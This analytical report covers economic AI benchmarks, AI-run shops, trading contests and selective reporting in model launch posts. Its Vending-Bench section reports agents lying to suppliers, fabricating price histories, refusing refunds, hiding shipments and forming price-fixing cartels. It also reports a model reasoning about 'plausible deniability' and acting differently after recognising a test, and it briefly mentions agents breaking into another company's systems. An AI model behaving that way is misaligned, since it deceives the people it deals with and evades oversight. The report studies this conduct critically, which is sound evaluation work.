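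Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second, less forgiving version. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, change the terms after a deal or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders. Every run now lasts a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The original stopped after 2,000 messages, so an agent that did more each day got through fewer days. The score is now only the bank balance, excluding unsold stock.

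Early on, some models relied too much on their suppliers. For example, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have closed, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Gemini 3 Pro held the record at $5,478 until Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was first with $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol was second with $14,428.

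Chance could explain why Astra ranks above Sol, because Andon Labs puts a margin of $1,074 either side of Astra's average. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Subtracting those fees from the balances would cut Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

### Project Vend and other real shops

In June 2025 Anthropic described a real version of the test, Project Vend, which it set up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop there for about a month. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which were to generate profits by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

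Claudius lost nearly 20% of the shop's value, according to Ground News' *Here's What Happened when AI Was Put in Charge*. It priced goods below cost, invented a supplier and made up a payment account. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better models and a better setup could fix most of the failures.

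The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The shopkeeper could now check customer records and its stock. A second agent made custom merchandise, and a third acted as chief executive. The number of discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive was added, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. The business expanded to New York and London, and unprofitable weeks became rare.

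Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is decent evidence that an AI can run a small office shop at a profit, but not of which change made the difference. It acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated, because the company kept changing the set-up. It also combines the profits of all the locations, so profits at one could hide losses at another. The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate the agents and that the agents made legal errors.

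In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar pair of agents at a kiosk in the newspaper's offices. One Claude agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000. Despite the supervision, they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Businesses with ordinary overheads are harder still to run profitably. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna received $100,000 and manages two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent is $90,000 a year, while the simulated vending machine costs $730 a year and has no staff. In September both the shop and a café in Stockholm were still losing money, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026),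 a Japanese summary of the company's own account. Andon Labs expects both to become profitable as models improve.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. By December 2026, one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Seven others had each made at most four sales and lost between $18 and $177. The businesses may be too new to judge, but none of the eight is evidence that agents that earn a high balance in simulation will also do well in a real market.

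### Alpha Arena and luck

Trading contests take the idea further, because the agent produces nothing but profit. In its Alpha Arena contest, the company Nof1 gave six models the same prompts and $10,000 each of real money, and they traded cryptocurrency futures for just over a fortnight. The first season ended on 3 November 2025. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

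| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Luck could easily explain who won. DeepSeek was in first place at one point with a gain of 46%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025). It then lost about $4,100, more than twice the final gap between first and second place, so DeepSeek would have won if the contest had closed before that loss.

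A rough calculation shows how little a fortnight can establish. The Sharpe ratio is a trader's return above a safe investment, divided by the variability of that return. If the annual ratio is S, the expected strength of the evidence after T years, measured in standard errors, is:

t = S × √T

Researchers usually want the t-statistic to be at least 2. A good trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would reach only about 0.2 after two weeks and would need four years to reach 2. Even an exceptional trader with a Sharpe ratio of 3 would need more than five months.

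The losses are better evidence than the ranking. Four of the six models lost over 40% of their money in about two weeks, which at least shows that they took large risks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini bet on falling prices more than the other models did. This habit pays off in a falling market and loses money in a rising one, so it would need testing in both.

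The ranking changed the next season. Grok 4.20 came first with an average gain of 12%, and GPT-5.1 came second, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). The models were newer, so the change was not necessarily luck. Grok also made money in all four of that season's competitions, which is more impressive than a single win, but a trader with an even chance of profit in each would do the same one time in 16, and more often if the four results were correlated. Nof1, the organiser, warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes might be luck and promised more statistical rigour in later seasons.

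### What agents did to raise their profit

In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the agent that its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that it will be judged "solely" on that balance. In the Arena version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The Arena prompt used to test Claude Mythos Preview also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for that model.

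Under these conditions, many of the leading models deceived suppliers or customers or agreed on prices with competitors. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when the model wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This excludes memory errors, which are common.

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
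|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected price-fixing about 30 times |
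| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about a refund and its purchase history; tried to fix prices |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what an earlier distributor had charged.

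Price-fixing was most obvious in the Arena. Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to raise the price of bottled water to $3 and congratulated itself on the result. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors and ways of dividing up products, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Over six Arena games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, or about $1.42 a game.

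TechFeed points out that days before these results drew press attention, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings may be correct, because a model can be honest on average across many kinds of test and still lie when its instructions reward only profit.

Comparisons between models rest on few runs. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. The extra emails do not fully explain the difference, because Fable 5 also wrote about coordination more than twice as often per email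 as Opus 4.8.

Cheating did not reliably produce the highest balance. GPT-6 Astra came first without lying, so neither the instructions nor the market requires lying. Fable 5 made less than Opus 4.7 when run alone, and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* offers another explanation. At its highest setting, the model reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and it earned more when it reasoned less.

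### Whether the agents knew it was a simulation

Some models clearly recognized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. This supports the charitable explanation that the model cheated because it believed nobody would be hurt. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it do so, and Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided conduct that was easy to detect rather than conduct that was especially harmful.

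By November 2026, a model had recognised the test it was taking. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. The model suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that complaints were test questions. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. It came 12th, although it led the Remote Labor Index that month. Its suspicions may have made it too cautious, but only a comparison with runs in which it did not recognise the test could show that.

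The results from real shops don't show whether the simulated misconduct would also occur in a real business. Claudius was too generous to its customers, not dishonest for profit, but it was a much older model with different instructions. A fair comparison would give the same current model the same goal in a simulation and in a real shop.

### Profit and the transcripts

Vending-Bench 2 bases the score on the agent's balance alone, so an agent that lies to save 35 cents on each of 1,000 sodas gains the same $350 as one that bargains honestly. AutomationBench, by contrast, gives zero to an agent that breaks a guardrail. An agent that withholds refunds in Vending-Bench 2 probably loses no later sales, because the factors that Andon Labs lists as driving sales include the day, the season, the weather and the price, but not the shop's reputation. A dishonest owner of a real shop would risk lost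 customers, disputed card payments and fines, so a dishonest agent's simulated profit overstates what a real business would earn.

The difference is visible only in the transcripts, and each run has 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The September 2026 report covered 18 solo runs, or 54,000 to 108,000 messages, not counting the Arena. There are therefore probably more cases than those reported. Others who republish the scores can also leave out the findings. Epoch AI, for example, takes its results from the public leaderboard and uses the final balance as the headline score.

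Defenders of these experiments can reply that the experiments are what revealed this conduct. Vending-Bench began as part of a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and its makers particularly wanted to know when an AI could acquire money on its own. A test with no reward for lying would have been unlikely to reveal that Opus 5.5 invents price histories, and a grader who saw only a finished spreadsheet could not have caught it. Andon Labs' founders say they run real shops for a similar reason. They expect AI-run businesses to arrive anyway and want to run them first, while monitoring every interaction. According to Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs has its own section in the Mythos Preview system card, so the findings have reached at least one developer's safety reporting.

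The reply justifies running the experiments, but not ranking the agents by balance alone. *AutoVend* reports that some newer business simulations already trace gains and losses to particular actions. Applying the same method to Vending-Bench could show how much of each agent's balance came from unpaid refunds, price fixing and false quotes.

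## What developers report when they release a model

A developer releasing a new model has dozens of test results to choose from but puts only a few in the opening lines of its announcement, and news reports tend to repeat those. OpenAI's choices changed several times between April 2025 and November 2026, from coding contests and exams to comparisons with professionals, and then to cost per task. Its openings tend to use the comparison that favours OpenAI most, while the full results are more balanced.

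### OpenAI's launch posts

The table covers the last new flagship model OpenAI announced in each half-year up to November 2026, plus GPT-6 Astra, which began a new generation.

| Date | Model | Tests in the opening | Economic-value benchmarks | Unit | Where safety results appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | o3 | Codeforces, SWE-bench, MMMU | SWE-Lancer, among the coding results | Dollars earned | Separate section after the results |
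| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | GDPval, then coding, science and maths | GDPval, in first place | Share of comparisons won or tied | Separate section near the end |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (preview) | Coding, biology and cybersecurity tests | None | None | System card, for further safety tests |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3, ExploitBench | Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, in the results tables | Percentage score | Opening, separate section and results table |
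| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Agents' Last Exam | Agents' Last Exam, in first place | Points ahead, and share of a rival's cost | Not in the opening |

OpenAI (2025) began its o3 announcement with records in competitive programming, bug fixing and exam questions with images. o3 scored $65,250 on SWE-Lancer, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI*. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 eight months later, it listed GDPval first and titled the first results section "Economically valuable tasks". It moved SWE-Lancer to an appendix and reported the result as a percentage instead of in dollars. GPT-5.2 scored 74.6%, after OpenAI left out 40 of the 237 problems because they did not run on its systems.

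OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with near-perfect scores in mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and hacking. It omits GDPval but reports scores on two other economic-value benchmarks further down, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Two months later, Agents' Last Exam was listed first.

Economic-value benchmarks have therefore not steadily replaced exams at the top of OpenAI's posts. The company led with an economic-value benchmark when its model showed a large gain or a clear lead on it. This is consistent with choosing the most flattering result, but also with how OpenAI marketed each model. It sold GPT-5.2 as a model for professional work, and GPT-6 Astra mainly on its computer use, science and coding.

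The choice of releases affects the table, especially in the first half of 2026. For the June preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI published results in only three fields and promised more for the full release. Using April's GPT-5.5 instead would have added a GDPval score of 84.9% to the row. At the full launch of GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI gave most prominence to Agents' Last Exam and a coding index, according to *GPT-5.6 vs Fable 5* in the newsletter Roo.

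The position of safety results also changed. OpenAI put them near the end of the GPT-5.2 post, but the introduction to the GPT-6 Astra post reports how often the model went beyond its authorised target. OpenAI designed that test after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, which probably explains why the result appears so early.

### Other developers

The best evidence on other companies comes from Kan and colleagues, who wrote in November 2026 that GDPval and its derivatives, such as GDPval-AA, were still the most popular general-purpose benchmarks on major release pages. GDPval was then over a year old, and they considered it inadequate for current agents.

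They link to four release pages as examples: three from Anthropic, for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Fable and Mythos 5.1, and one from OpenAI, for GPT-5.6. Four examples can't establish how common the practice is, and none comes from Google or a Chinese company. The examples do show that a test built by OpenAI had become standard at Anthropic, its main competitor. But GDPval-AA has no human baseline, so a score from this family on a release page may give no information about how a model compares with a person.

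The Chinese developer MiniMax used a stricter measure than OpenAI when it reported results on Agents' Last Exam. According to LLM Reference, MiniMax gave M3.1 Flash's full-pass rate of 29.6% rather than its partial-credit score of 55.0%. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit score of 59.3% rather than its full-pass rate of 34.2%. The announced scores differ by almost 30 points, while the full-pass rates differ by 4.6 points.

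There is less evidence about what Google reports. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) compared figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on coding, science, maths and reasoning tests, and separately described GDPval as a new benchmark that OpenAI was pushing. But Buntz chose the tests for readers in research and development, so they are a poor guide to what Google emphasised.

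### Ties in the GPT-5.2 headline

OpenAI's headline result for GPT-5.2 was that the model beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5. In the appendix to its post, OpenAI counts the same comparisons in two other ways.

| Counting method | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 32.1 |
| No ties allowed | 37.1% | 61.0% | 23.9 |
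| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 14.3 |

Subtracting clear wins from wins or ties shows that graders called 3.3% of GPT-5's comparisons ties, but 21.1% of GPT-5.2's. The extra ties account for more than half of the rise in the headline score (17.8 of 32.1 points). OpenAI does not explain the increase. The models' work may have become harder to distinguish from the professionals', or the graders may have become more willing to call a tie.

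GPT-5.2 was a large improvement over GPT-5 by any counting method, since losses fell from 61.2% to 29.1%. It also won far more often than it lost. But OpenAI led the post with the counting method that gave the highest score and the largest rise. The post compared GPT-5.2 with GPT-5 and left out Claude Opus 4.1, which was the best model when GDPval came out and scored 47.6%.

### From expert quality to cost per task

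OpenAI was already reporting cost in its posts in 2025. Its o3 announcement plotted the model's cost against its scores on a maths competition and a science exam. OpenAI later said that GPT-5.2 produced GDPval deliverables more than 11 times as fast as professionals and at less than 1% of the cost, and used the cost figure to support its claim about the quality of the work.

In 2026 developers increasingly compared models with one another on cost. In July OpenAI promised "better performance per unit cost" in its launch text for GPT-5.6, as copied in Tabbit's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 release notes and benchmark results*. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that pricing by the token, the unit of text on which developers base their fees, no longer made sense. He told reporters that customers want "the price per task", TechRepublic reported. In November the first result that OpenAI gave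 for GPT-6.2 Astra included cost per task.

Brockman has a good argument, since the cost of a task depends on the number of tokens the model uses as well as the price of each token. A model with expensive tokens can therefore still be cheap to run. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, gives an example from September. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's composite index, but the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable, mainly because Astra produced less output.

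OpenAI has not explained the change of headline, but there are probably two reasons for it. First, once a model wins or ties 85% of comparisons with professionals, a better model can add only a few points, while costs can still differ twentyfold. Second, businesses that already use AI are choosing between models, not between a model and an employee. But a cost per task doesn't show how a model compares with a person, so one model can look cheap next to another even when neither does the work well enough to use.

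Models can also rank in opposite orders on quality and cost. On Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the first version of Agents' Last Exam, the order of the top three models by full passes is reversed when they are ranked by cost. The costs per attempt and per full pass below are calculated from the estimated cost of running each model on all 147 tasks.

| Model | Full passes | Cost of the run | Cost per attempt | Cost per full pass |
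|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | $1,340 | $9.12 | $23.86 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | $1,100 | $7.48 | $21.88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | $318 | $2.16 | $6.72 |

Which ranking matters depends on what happens after a failure. If a person must redo each failed task, the expected cost is:

total cost = cost per attempt + (1 − pass rate) × cost of redoing the task

Sol has the lowest total as long as redoing a task costs less than about $116. Above that, Opus has the lowest total despite costing the most per attempt, because its extra successes save more than its higher fees add. At $361, the average cost of a professional's work in GDPval's cost model, the totals would be $232 for Opus, $245 for Astra and $247 for Sol. The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure, and it leaves out the cost of checking, which should be similar for all three.

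The cost per task also depends on the model's reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at five effort levels, with the average task costing $1.42 at the lowest and $6.24 at the highest. Costs also change quickly as new models come out. According to the Japanese news site Mynavi News, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's composite score of 57 in November, at $1.01 a task.

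### "5.5 points ahead at 5% of the cost"

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that GPT-6.2 Astra finished 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam "at just 5% of the cost". *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, an article on the Polish technology site Tabletowo, reports that Astra scored 78.3% at $2.89 a task and Fable scored 72.8% at $60.05. These figures match the claim, as $2.89 is 4.8% of $60.05.

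The scores include partial credit, so they do not show what share of tasks either model finished. The model with more partial credit often has more full passes too, but not always. On Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.5 points in partial credit but has 52 full passes to Opus's 53. The leaderboard lists neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2, so neither has a public full-pass result.

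IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI also ran the two models at different effort settings, "xhigh" for Astra and the maximum for Fable. Each company defines its own settings, so even settings with the same name might not mean equal effort. Using the maximum probably raised both Fable's score and its cost. If Fable's cost varied between settings by a factor of 4.4, as GPT-6 Astra's does, its lowest setting would cost about $13.65 a task. Astra would then cost 21% as much as Fable, instead of 5%, though Fable would probably also score lower.

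Fable's score also covers only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the other nine used a fallback model. Anthropic's safety filters can block a request to Fable, and an optional feature passes blocked requests to another Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a graduate-level science test with the fallback, and came second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th.

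Even with full marks on the nine tasks missing from its results, Fable would average 74.8% over all 122 tasks, below Astra's 78.3%. On the 113 tasks the models share, Astra leads by between 3.8 and 11.7 points, depending on Astra's scores on the other nine.

The 5.5-point lead could be partly luck, because 122 tasks is a small sample. If the two models' scores were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference could be as wide as 11 points. The true margin is narrower, because both models attempted mostly the same tasks and would tend to do badly on the same ones, but it may still exceed 5.5 points. The twentyfold difference in cost is much too large to be due to chance.

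"Cost" here means the estimated cost of running the model, but an employer also has to pay someone to check the result. In GDPval's cost model, reviewing a deliverable costs $86 on average. Adding that to each model's running cost gives $88.89 for Astra and $146.05 for Fable, so Astra would cost 61% as much as Fable. Review costs may differ for the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but for any work that needs careful checking, the saving would be much smaller than 95%.

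OpenAI also led with the test on which its cost advantage was greatest. Tabletowo lists scores and costs for six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra's lead in points | Astra's cost as a share of Fable's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 72.8%, $60.05 | 78.3%, $2.89 | 5.5 | 5% |
| BenchCAD Core (3D parts) | 83.5%, $50.77 | 82.5%, $5.43 | −1.0 | 11% |
| FrontierCode | 45.6%, $44.70 | 44.2%, $5.97 | −1.4 | 13% |
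| Terminal-Bench Science | 73.3%, $45.21 | 77.1%, $7.15 | 3.8 | 16% |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 7.2%, $39.84 | 15.0%, $6.35 | 7.8 | 16% |
| AutomationBench | 51.4%, $4.64 | 52.4%, $0.83 | 1.0 | 18% |

On the other five, Astra costs between 11% and 18% as much as Fable. Fable scores slightly higher on two of them. It also leads Artificial Analysis's composite index by 65 to 62, according to Mynavi News.

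A reader can conclude that Astra is far cheaper to run than Fable at its maximum setting, and that its work on these tasks is probably at least as good on average. The headline does not show that Astra completes more tasks, that it is the better model overall or that a business would cut its costs by 95%. Some coverage also misstated the cost difference. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* says Astra was "5% less expensive per task", which would make it cost $57 per task.

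### How selective the reporting is

The newsletter Roo made the same complaint about GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 beat Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points on Agents' Last Exam, but Artificial Analysis's broader index still ranked Fable 5 higher. The newsletter argued that GPT-5.6 was ahead mainly on the two tests OpenAI had chosen to highlight.

OpenAI later published figures that support part of this. In its September results tables for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam to Fable 5's 48.7%, a lead of only 4.9 points. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5 leads by 62.1 to 60.9. The lead on Agents' Last Exam may differ from the earlier one because of a change in how the leaderboard handled Fable's fallback answers, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

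The test set-up can change a headline score even more. OpenAI opened its GPT-6 Astra post with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and mentioned its choice of harness in a footnote. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model got this score in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. In the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize calls both results state of the art.

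OpenAI built SWE-Lancer and GDPval, and it reported that an Anthropic model came first on both when they were released, which a company interested only in promoting itself would not have done. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not design the tests around its own models. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI chooses what to report in launch posts, since it put GDPval at the top of one only after its own model scored highest.

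The results tables are better evidence about the posts. In OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra, 27 rows include a score for an Anthropic or Google model, and a competitor leads in five. Those five include two Artificial Analysis indices and Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% to Astra's 57.2%. OpenAI also said in the post that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

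When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it also reported a low score on GDP.pdf, a benchmark built outside the company. Each of its 100 tasks requires a model to read the kind of documents that professionals use, such as loan agreements, discharge summaries and wiring diagrams. In one task, a claims handler has to decide from photos and a storm map whether hail damaged a roof. Models placed the house inside the hail zone when the map showed it outside, and missed visible damage in the photos, but confidently presented their conclusions in a neat table.

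OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on GDP.pdf, alongside results such as 94.6% on a graduate-level science test. Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf and benefits from attention to it, calls this one of the lowest capability scores that OpenAI reported for the model. OpenAI did not have to include the score, but a low score can still be good publicity if competitors do worse, so the number alone does not prove that OpenAI was being modest. It did give customers a reason to doubt that the model could handle routine paperwork.

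These cases suggest that OpenAI is selective about which results it headlines but does not hide most unfavourable ones. This disclosure helps readers who go through the tables and footnotes, but its usefulness depends on outsiders being able to check the tests. Anyone can download the 220 public GDPval tasks, and Artificial Analysis has used them to run its own comparison.

OpenAI describes GDPval v2 as an internal benchmark of long projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models OpenAI tested, beating GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 points with 22% fewer output tokens. Because the tasks are unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether a competitor would have scored highest under different settings.

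Keeping tasks private is useful because developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen. Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 45% over a few versions in 2026 to discourage memorisation, according to TRT Haber. But Artificial Analysis does not sell the models it ranks, whereas OpenAI writes and runs GDPval v2 and sells the model that comes first. OpenAI could keep the tasks secret and still let an independent organisation run the test and publish the scores.

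## Whether developers train for these tests

A developer can prepare for a private benchmark without seeing it, by training on similar work. Developers spend heavily on such training, and several of the companies that sell them training tasks also publish economic-value benchmarks. It is harder to show that developers do this training because of the benchmarks, since paying customers want the same improvements.

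### How a professional task becomes training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies often build and sell tasks and environments together, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI. A task is an instruction with a grader, and an environment is what the model works in, such as a set of files, an imitation of Excel or a copy of a shopping website.

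Surge AI built an environment around a fictional online shop for computer parts. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop with over 2,500 linked records of customers, orders and products, which the agent can search and change using 23 tools. Experts wrote the customer-support tasks and their rubrics. One criterion requires the agent to notice that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. The researchers had the Chinese model GLM 4.6 attempt each of 1,000 tasks 16 times. A language model checked every final answer against the rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

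The training method, called GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. In its simplest form:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

Suppose four attempts at a task meet 12, 15, 15 and 18 of its 20 criteria. Their rewards are 0.60, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.90. Subtracting the average, 0.75, gives advantages of −0.15, 0, 0 and +0.15. Training then makes the choices in the best attempt more likely and those in the worst less likely. After one round of this training, GLM 4.6's full-pass rate on 150 other tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, above Claude Opus 4.5's 33.5%.

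If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Under a full-pass rule, all four attempts above would score zero, so partial credit is more useful for training even when a full pass means more to an employer. Vidgen and colleagues make this point about APEX-Agents. A task's difficulty matters for the same reason. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping tasks that the model passes about 70% of the time.

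Many of the newer benchmarks could serve as training environments with little change. Each public DAYJOB task comes with its files, rubric and judge's instructions. Finley and colleagues call the share of criteria met the "reward", a term from reinforcement learning. Mercor describes the software it released with APEX-Agents as infrastructure for running and evaluating agents in reinforcement-learning environments.

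### Companies that sell training and publish tests

Training is probably a much bigger business than testing for these suppliers. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that customers asked for training environments perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as they asked for benchmarks.

Mercor, which made APEX-Agents, depends heavily on AI developers for revenue. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, a maker of training environments, in July.

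Surge AI made DAYJOB and GDP.pdf. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate that the company had annual revenue of close to $1 billion. They believe that it also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments contributed greatly to the abilities of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

Scale AI, which built the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, has a different conflict of interest. The main concern is its ties to Meta, which develops its own models, more than its ties to customers. Scale AI had revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024, but several developers mostly stopped buying from it after Meta took a large stake, because they did not want Meta to see what data they were ordering. It still produces evaluations and has some data contracts.

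According to Kan and colleagues, GDPx divides the work among 14 partners, including Fleet for the alignment tasks, Datacurve for software engineering and LatchBio for biology. Kourabi and Patel name Fleet among the companies that build training environments.

The overlap makes sense because a test of difficult legal work and a training set for it both need lawyers to write the tasks and rubrics. Kan and colleagues say that specialised benchmarks have improved over the past year largely because of start-ups that build training environments. They also argue that a task written without real expertise may be hard only because it is unfair.

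The arrangement still creates two problems. A supplier benefits when its test shows models failing at work it sells training tasks for. Also, a developer may have bought thousands of tasks written by the same experts with the same style of rubric. That gives it practice for the supplier's test that its competitors may not have had. Some purchases are exclusive and cost roughly four to five times the ordinary price. Leaderboard rankings could therefore partly reflect which tasks each developer bought and from which supplier.

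Suppliers sell to competing developers and would lose credibility with all of them if they rigged a test. Mercor has also published every APEX-Agents task, so outsiders can judge whether the tasks are fair. These are good reasons to doubt deliberate favouritism, but customers still gain an advantage by practising on a supplier's training tasks. Readers could better assess that advantage if suppliers disclosed which ranked developers are customers and whether the same people wrote the test and the training tasks.

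### What developers have said and bought

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to produce clearer, better-designed slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of fields such as law, sales, finance and accounting. It gives the model's GDPval v2 result in the same part of the announcement. OpenAI also says it trained the earlier GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which lowers the cost per task. OpenAI does not say in either statement that it trained the model to score well on a benchmark.

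Kourabi and Patel say the improvements on PowerPoint and Excel tasks that developers advertise come directly from more reinforcement learning. The purchases that they and others report show how much developers will pay for this training.

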